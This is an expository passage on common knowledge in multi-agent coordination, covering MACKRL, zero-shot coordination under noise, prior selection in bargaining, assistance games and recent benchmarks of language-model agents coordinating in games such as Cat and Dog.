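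Small groups usually have more common knowledge than large ones, but the members of a small group can coordinate only with each other. MACKRL learns how to make this trade-off with three levels of controllers:

1. The *pair selector* uses what is common knowledge in the whole team to divide it into pairs, with one agent left over if the number is odd.
2. Each *pair controller* uses what is common knowledge within its pair either to choose a joint action or to delegate.
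3. After delegation, each agent's own controller chooses an action based on everything that agent has observed.

The team follows one branch of this tree during play. In training, the algorithm sums the probability of the chosen joint action over all the branches that could have led to it, so controllers on the other branches learn too.

Foerster and colleagues first tested MACKRL on a small game in which two agents each choose one of five actions. One of two payoff tables applies, with equal probability. In table A, the agents earn the maximum of 1 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 5. In table B, they earn it if one chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 5. In some rounds it is common knowledge which table applies, and in the rest each agent has a separate 50% chance of seeing it (75% in the final version). MACKRL did as well as independent learners when the table was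 never common knowledge, and as well as a central policy using only common knowledge when it always was. When the table was common knowledge in only some rounds, MACKRL beat both. It learned to choose the two actions jointly when the table was common knowledge and to let each agent choose separately when it was not.

Delegation helps when the table is not common knowledge. A policy that uses only common knowledge can then earn at most 0.5 on average. Suppose instead that the first agent always chooses action 1, while the second chooses action 1 for table A and action 5 for table B, and guesses if it cannot see the table. At the 50% setting, they earn 0.75. The first agent does not need to see the table, as long as both agents share this division of roles.

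*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a theorem Nayyar and colleagues proved in 2013 generalises this. The theorem involves an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents have in common, and who gives each agent a rule for turning its private information into an action. If the common information never shrinks, the coordinator's best plan does exactly as well as the best the separate agents could do. Common information is therefore enough to plan with, provided the plan tells agents how to use their private information. When agents have no common information, the coordinator must assign probabilities to all their possible histories, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

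The second test used battles in the game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. With three identical soldiers on each side, MACKRL and a comparison method without joint choices both won more than 90% of the time. With two types of unit and five units on each side, MACKRL learned faster and finished with a higher win rate. It also had about three times as many parameters as the comparison method, which may explain part of the difference. However, its pair controllers learned to delegate in most situations where few enemies were common knowledge to the pair, as one would expect if the advantage came from common knowledge.

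One of MACKRL's two practical limits is that the number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of agents, from 3 for three agents to 15 for five and 10,395 (11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3) for eleven.

The other limit is that agents must observe shared objects identically. If sensor noise gives two agents slightly different inputs, their copies of the policy produce slightly different probabilities. They can disagree less often by going through the same shuffled list of options and each taking the first one that its own probabilities allow. If δ is the total variation distance between their probabilities (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of options), then with the best such procedure they disagree at most 2δ/(1 + δ) of the time, which is just under 10% for δ = 0.05. Foerster and colleagues found that MACKRL still worked under moderate noise with a simpler version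 of this procedure.

### Partners who have never met

MACKRL's agents learn together and end up with the same policy, but robots from two different companies would not share one. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced *zero-shot coordination*, the problem of getting independently developed agents to coordinate at their first meeting. In the setting described in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the developers may agree on a learning rule but not on random seeds, and then train their agents separately. Researchers compare *self-play*, in which an agent works with a copy of itself, with *cross-play*, in which it works with an independently trained partner.

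Self-play and cross-play can give very different results. Suppose two agents earn a reward if they pull the same one of three identical levers. In self-play, each agent settles on a lever and always succeeds. In cross-play, two such agents match only a third of the time. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that agents may fail to cooperate even when they are trained with the same algorithm and differ only in their seeds. Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, shuffles the interchangeable parts of a task during training, so that an agent gains nothing by favouring "lever 1" and has to look for something that distinguishes one lever from the others.

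Researchers have since made the test harder by extending it from partners trained with the same algorithm to partners trained by other methods and to human players, as *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes. *Who Needs to Know?* (2023) uses epistemic logic to represent what an agent knows about its partner as the set of partner policies that the agent cannot tell apart, and examines how much of this knowledge the agents need to coordinate optimally.

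### When each developer has a different version of the task

In zero-shot coordination, the agents have no agreed policy, but the task is still common knowledge. In practice, this means that every developer trains with an identical simulator. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that this is unrealistic for, say, rescue robots that several manufacturers send to the same earthquake.

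In their version, nature draws the true task E* from a distribution P(E). Each agent i then receives its own inaccurate copy E_i, drawn from a noise model P_i(E_i | E*). The agents must coordinate in E*, which none of them sees directly. Only the distribution and the noise models are common knowledge.

Anwar and colleagues reduce this to ordinary zero-shot coordination by constructing a larger task. Each state of the larger task is a pair (s, E*), where s is a state of the original task and E* is the true task. Each agent observes its own E_i along with everything else it observes. An agent's uncertainty about the task is now part of its uncertainty about the current state. The larger task is common knowledge, so existing training methods apply. The same construction works in the valve example if the modeller adds runs for every program that machine A might be using.

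One of the test games again has three levers. Their true rewards average 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and each agent sees them with its own noise. If the agents pull the same lever, they both get its reward; otherwise they lose 2. Agents with a convention of always pulling the first lever would earn 5 on average without looking at the rewards, but strangers have no such convention. In a longer version, the agents play 16 rounds and see each other's previous move. In two other grid games, agents are unsure how fast their partner moves or how far it can see.

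| Training | Result in cross-play |
|---|---|
| Self-play on noisy tasks | Usually poor |
| Noisy zero-shot coordination, with a fixed noise model | Good if the partner has the same noise; otherwise only as good as if both had the larger noise |
| The same, with noise models that vary during training | Good even with unequal noise, if the game lasts several rounds |

In the 16-round game, when one agent saw the rewards perfectly and the other saw them with a noise level of 5, agents trained on varying noise did about as well as two agents that both saw perfectly. The poorly informed agent could learn from its partner's moves. In the one-round game it could not, and varying the noise made almost no difference. In the grid game with unknown speeds, even the best agents sometimes failed to coordinate by the end.

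This approach assumes common knowledge of the noise model instead of the task. Varying the noise during training changes the assumption again, to common knowledge of a distribution over noise models. Anwar and colleagues found that agents can do without exact agreement on these assumptions, at least in the 16-round game. Agents still coordinated well when each was told its partner's noise level with an error, with standard deviations of up to 2. They also did well after training on an incorrect task distribution that treated all tasks as equally likely.

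The agents do need to be trained in the same way. When Anwar and colleagues paired an agent trained on varying noise with one trained on fixed noise, the pair did little better than two agents trained on fixed noise. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem alone. Even without noise, coordination also got worse as the number of agents rose to five, the most the team managed to train.

MACKRL and noisy zero-shot coordination both train small networks from scratch for one game at a time. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead train agents on a wide variety of tasks, using generators that can create billions of them. These agents worked with people better than agents trained by competing methods did, and Jha and colleagues suggest that variety teaches agents general norms of cooperation. In *Zero-Shot Coordination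 among LLM Agents* (2026), language models write the policies as short programs in separate runs, and only a shared text can make the programs compatible.

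## Coordination among language-model agents and with the people they act for

In zero-shot coordination, all agents work for the same reward. AI systems that act for different principals may differ in their goals as well as their training, so the principals have more to settle in advance.

### What principals have to agree on first

Suppose two companies that want fair deals each build an agent to bargain for them. One trains its agent to take turns getting the better outcome, while the other trains its agent to insist on equal payoffs. Each agent does well with copies of itself, but when the two meet, each may punish the other for breaking a rule the other was never trained to follow. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium selection problem*, because there are several stable ways to behave and the players must all settle on the same one.

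Beliefs cause a similar difficulty, the *prior selection problem*. A *prior* is the probability an agent gives to something before it sees evidence. The standard analysis of games with private information assumes that all players have the same prior and that this is common knowledge. But there is no reason to expect this assumption to hold for agents that different principals develop separately. Many priors about another agent's hidden intentions are reasonable, and observation may do little to narrow them down.

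For example, agent A threatens to do 100 units of damage to agent B unless B hands over 20. A may have bound itself to carry out the threat, or it may be bluffing. A bluffer would make the same threat, so B can't tell which from the threat alone. B should give in if it thinks the probability that A is bound is above 20%, since 0.2 × 100 = 20. Suppose B puts this probability at 10%, but A believes that B puts it at 30%. A expects B to give in, so it binds itself and makes the threat. B refuses, and A carries out the threat, which harms both.

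A would have seen no point in the threat if it had known B's estimate. A shared prior, even an inaccurate one, prevents the damage provided A knows B has it. A chance match is not enough, because if both developers had chosen 10% but A believed B's figure was 30%, A would still make the threat.

The principals can avoid such mistakes by coordinating before they deploy their agents. They could build a single agent for everyone, but rivals may be unable to agree on that. More modestly, they could agree on a procedure for dangerous encounters, such as a formula that turns the evidence both agents have seen into one probability for both to use. Averaging the estimates the agents report would not work, because B gains by understating how seriously it takes the threat.

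### One person and one machine

The usual model of the vertical problem, between a principal and their agent, is the *assistance game*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows which goal it depends on. The robot starts with a prior over possible goals and updates it by watching the person. In the model, both know everything else: the possible actions and their effects, the list of possible goals, and the prior. The best joint plan specifies how the person acts for each goal and how the robot interprets those actions, so it works only if both follow it.

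A robot may assume that a person is teaching it when she is not. Suppose a woman puts a cup in a dishwasher with its handle facing left. The handle's direction may be part of the lesson if she is teaching the robot, but it means nothing if she is just loading the cup. A robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching will turn every handle to the left. Watching her for longer may make it more confident in its mistake, because it treats each new accidental detail as part of the lesson.

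### Private knowledge and shared knowledge

Researchers can write down what each language-model agent knows and see whether the agents act on it. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tests this with a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one example, player 1 is a tailor, player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

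| Condition | Who knows what | Expected choice | How often most models made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Both players know both professions | stitches | Less than half the time |
| Asymmetric | Player 1 knows both professions, player 2 only their own | scalpel | About 20–30% |
| Zero Knowledge | Each player knows only their own profession | bicycle | About 10–30% if instructed to think about the other player's knowledge, otherwise almost never |

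Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 1,260 games, using ten pairs of professions and three versions of the instructions. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the rest, succeeding in nearly 100% of games in the Symmetric and Asymmetric conditions. But even it struggled in the Zero Knowledge condition unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew.

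The models' main error was treating private knowledge as shared. In the Asymmetric condition, player 1 often chose "fabric" or "stitches", although player 2 could not know that player 1 was a tailor. One model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession, although the model's instructions stated the opposite. In the Zero Knowledge condition, players usually failed because at least one chose the word for its own profession. A model playing a carpenter chose "sawdust", reasoning that an unknown partner might use the same logic. In other cases, models described everyone's knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate.

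Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the professions and words, which may have given it an advantage, and it also judged the models' reasoning. Rocca and colleagues also describe who knows what as common knowledge, but the instructions cover only a few levels of knowledge about knowledge. In the Asymmetric condition, player 2 learns that player 1 knows player 2's profession, but not whether player 1 knows of player 2's ignorance. A careful player 2 might therefore wonder whether player 1 expects "stitches". "Scalpel" is still the natural choice, but the reasoning behind it is less secure than it would be with common knowledge.

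### Cat and Dog

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, by a team at Oxford, uses the game Cat and Dog as its main test. The players know the same rules, but they know different things about each other and have no agreed way to use a signal.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability. Bob is behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice has three options:

- end the game, which earns the pair 1 point;
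- remove the wall, which costs 5 points but lets Bob see the animal;
- turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, which is free.

If the game continues, Bob can name the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. He can also decline to guess and earn 0.5. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. If Alice uses the light, and Bob guesses correctly with probability q, the pair expects

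10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This is at least 5 only if q is at least 0.75. The threshold has the form L / (L + M), as in the email game. Compared with removing the wall, a wrong guess loses L = 15 and a correct one gains M = 5, which gives 15/20 = 0.75. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well, so strangers have no reason to put q above one half, and Alice should remove the wall.

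The Oxford team tested *text agents*, which choose each move after reading a description of the game, and *code agents*, which write a program for both roles in advance. Code agents based on five models earned the following average scores, with and without a shared text of coordination principles:

| Who plays | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| One program in both roles (self-play) | 9.75 | 5.50 |
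| Two programs that the same model wrote separately | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without the text, programs by different models did worse than if Alice had ended the game. Gemini 3 Pro's programs earned a perfect 10 with each other but averaged −1.63 with those of other models. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged −7.5 even with each other, though this figure comes from only three pairs.

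Text agents made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but still used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural meaning was "dog". Some models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and instead turned on the light for both animals. The models acted as if they shared a convention with their copies, but their choices were too inconsistent to create one.

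Stronger models and more reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, because it more often assumed a convention that did not exist. Over the same range, the share of games in which the model removed the wall rose from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5, from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5, and from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained far below the older GPT-5.2. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. But Qwen3-14B may not have understood why removing the wall was right, because it did so less often when the team translated the game into German without changing the payoffs.

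The code agents ran on older models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 have since replaced these three. The results so far are mixed, so the newer models' greater general ability doesn't show that they coordinate better.

### Does the shared text create common knowledge?

The Oxford team's text, which it calls a *coordination-friendly definition*, instructs agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. An agent should choose something else if an equivalent signalling convention could replace the one it is considering, or if the players could swap roles.

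In Cat and Dog, this leads Alice to remove the wall. Four text agents based on different models then scored exactly 5 in all 16 pairings. Without the text, they averaged 3.3, and giving them examples of successful coordination in other games raised that average only to 4.3.

The text can also prevent useful conventions. In a ten-round version of the game, players can use the early rounds to agree on what a signal means and then earn up to 10 points a round. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with copies of itself, averaged 83 and 96 points without the text. With it, both played safe in every round and scored 50. In another game, two equally good conventions are worth 10 and a safe option is worth 8. Code agents based on different models averaged 9.5 without the text, because nearly all of them matched the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order. With the text, they averaged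 7.1.

Success in Cat and Dog does not show that the text works by being common knowledge. Once Alice has removed the wall, Bob only has to name an animal he can see, so he does not need to have the text or to know that Alice has it. Alice needs to follow the text and trust Bob to name the right animal. Giving the text to Alice alone should therefore work just as well in this game.

Shared knowledge would matter more in a game where the right move depends on the partner following the same principles. To test for it, researchers could give both agents the text but vary what each is told about the other's instructions. The code agents are told that their partners have "similar instructions", but not that they have the same text. Under the external definition of knowledge, the text is common knowledge if both agents have it in every run the modeller includes, even if they never use that fact.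 If an agent cannot tell its actual run from one in which its partner lacks the text, it does not even know that its partner has it.

### When shared habits are enough

Language models do much better when they only have to pick the same option from a list. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1.

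The models agreed with each other more than people did when told only to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people drew on cultural associations and the models favoured options in a central position. Telling the models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their score to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option on its list, which does not produce a match if the partner's list is in a different order.

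A high score means that the models agree with each other, possibly on answers that people would not choose. Aharon and colleagues tested coordination with people more directly, using recorded choices from an earlier experiment with students. In the experiment's game, two players divide disks on a board. Both say who should get each disk, and if they disagree, each player loses 20% of the disk's value. Students earned an average of 32 points when paired with GPT-oss-120B and 19 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B. Telling the smaller model to look for choices that stand out to people raised the students' average with it to 26.

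In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models only that the other players were running the same model. This knowledge can help in a game where players must match, because an agent can predict its partner's choice from its own. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is what the players earn in the worst symmetric equilibrium. In games that also have better equilibria, players can therefore score above 0 and still do worse than in one of those equilibria. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four.

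Smaller models often did well in matching games too, but several scored below −0.5 when the two players had to choose different actions. If both copies follow the same reasoning to the same choice, they fail. Coordination was also harder in games between two teams of two or three agents. With three actions, most of the models tested scored below 0 in nearly every type of team game. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two strongest models on these games because of the cost.

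Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap between these results and the failures described earlier. In a matching game, all players see the same options, so players with similar habits can make the same choice even if none of them considers what the others know. In Rocca and colleagues' task, each player has to set aside a profession that the other may not know about. In Cat and Dog, a habit helps only if Alice and Bob share it and apply it consistently, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one meaning of the light.

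### Testing for common knowledge itself

Tianqi Song and colleagues propose a more direct test in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They describe an experiment and the results they expect, but have not yet reported actual results. Groups of language-model agents would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and unlock a door together. Some groups would chat freely, some would have to state their own beliefs, and some would also have to state what they thought the other agents believed.

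Song and colleagues would count a group as having approximate common knowledge if the agents' beliefs about the key and about each other's beliefs agree, the agents acknowledge this to each other, and nobody changes their mind for at least three turns. They expect groups that discuss each other's beliefs to do best.

However, all messages would go into a transcript that every agent can see. If the transcript is part of each agent's local state, and all the agents receive each new message at the same time, then it is common knowledge that someone has posted the message, by the same argument as for processors with a shared memory. It may not be common knowledge that the message is true, but replies such as "I know that you know" would add nothing to the agents' knowledge of what has been posted. The experiment would therefore test whether language models use the common knowledge they already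 have from the transcript. Testing whether they can create common knowledge would require private or unreliable channels, which the researchers plan to study later.

Another approach is to keep track of knowledge outside the language model. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests actions and a separate logical component allows only those whose knowledge conditions hold. Nasiri and colleagues prove results about a simplified version but report no tests of a working system. Their rules can refer to what one agent knows about another's knowledge, but have no operator for common knowledge.
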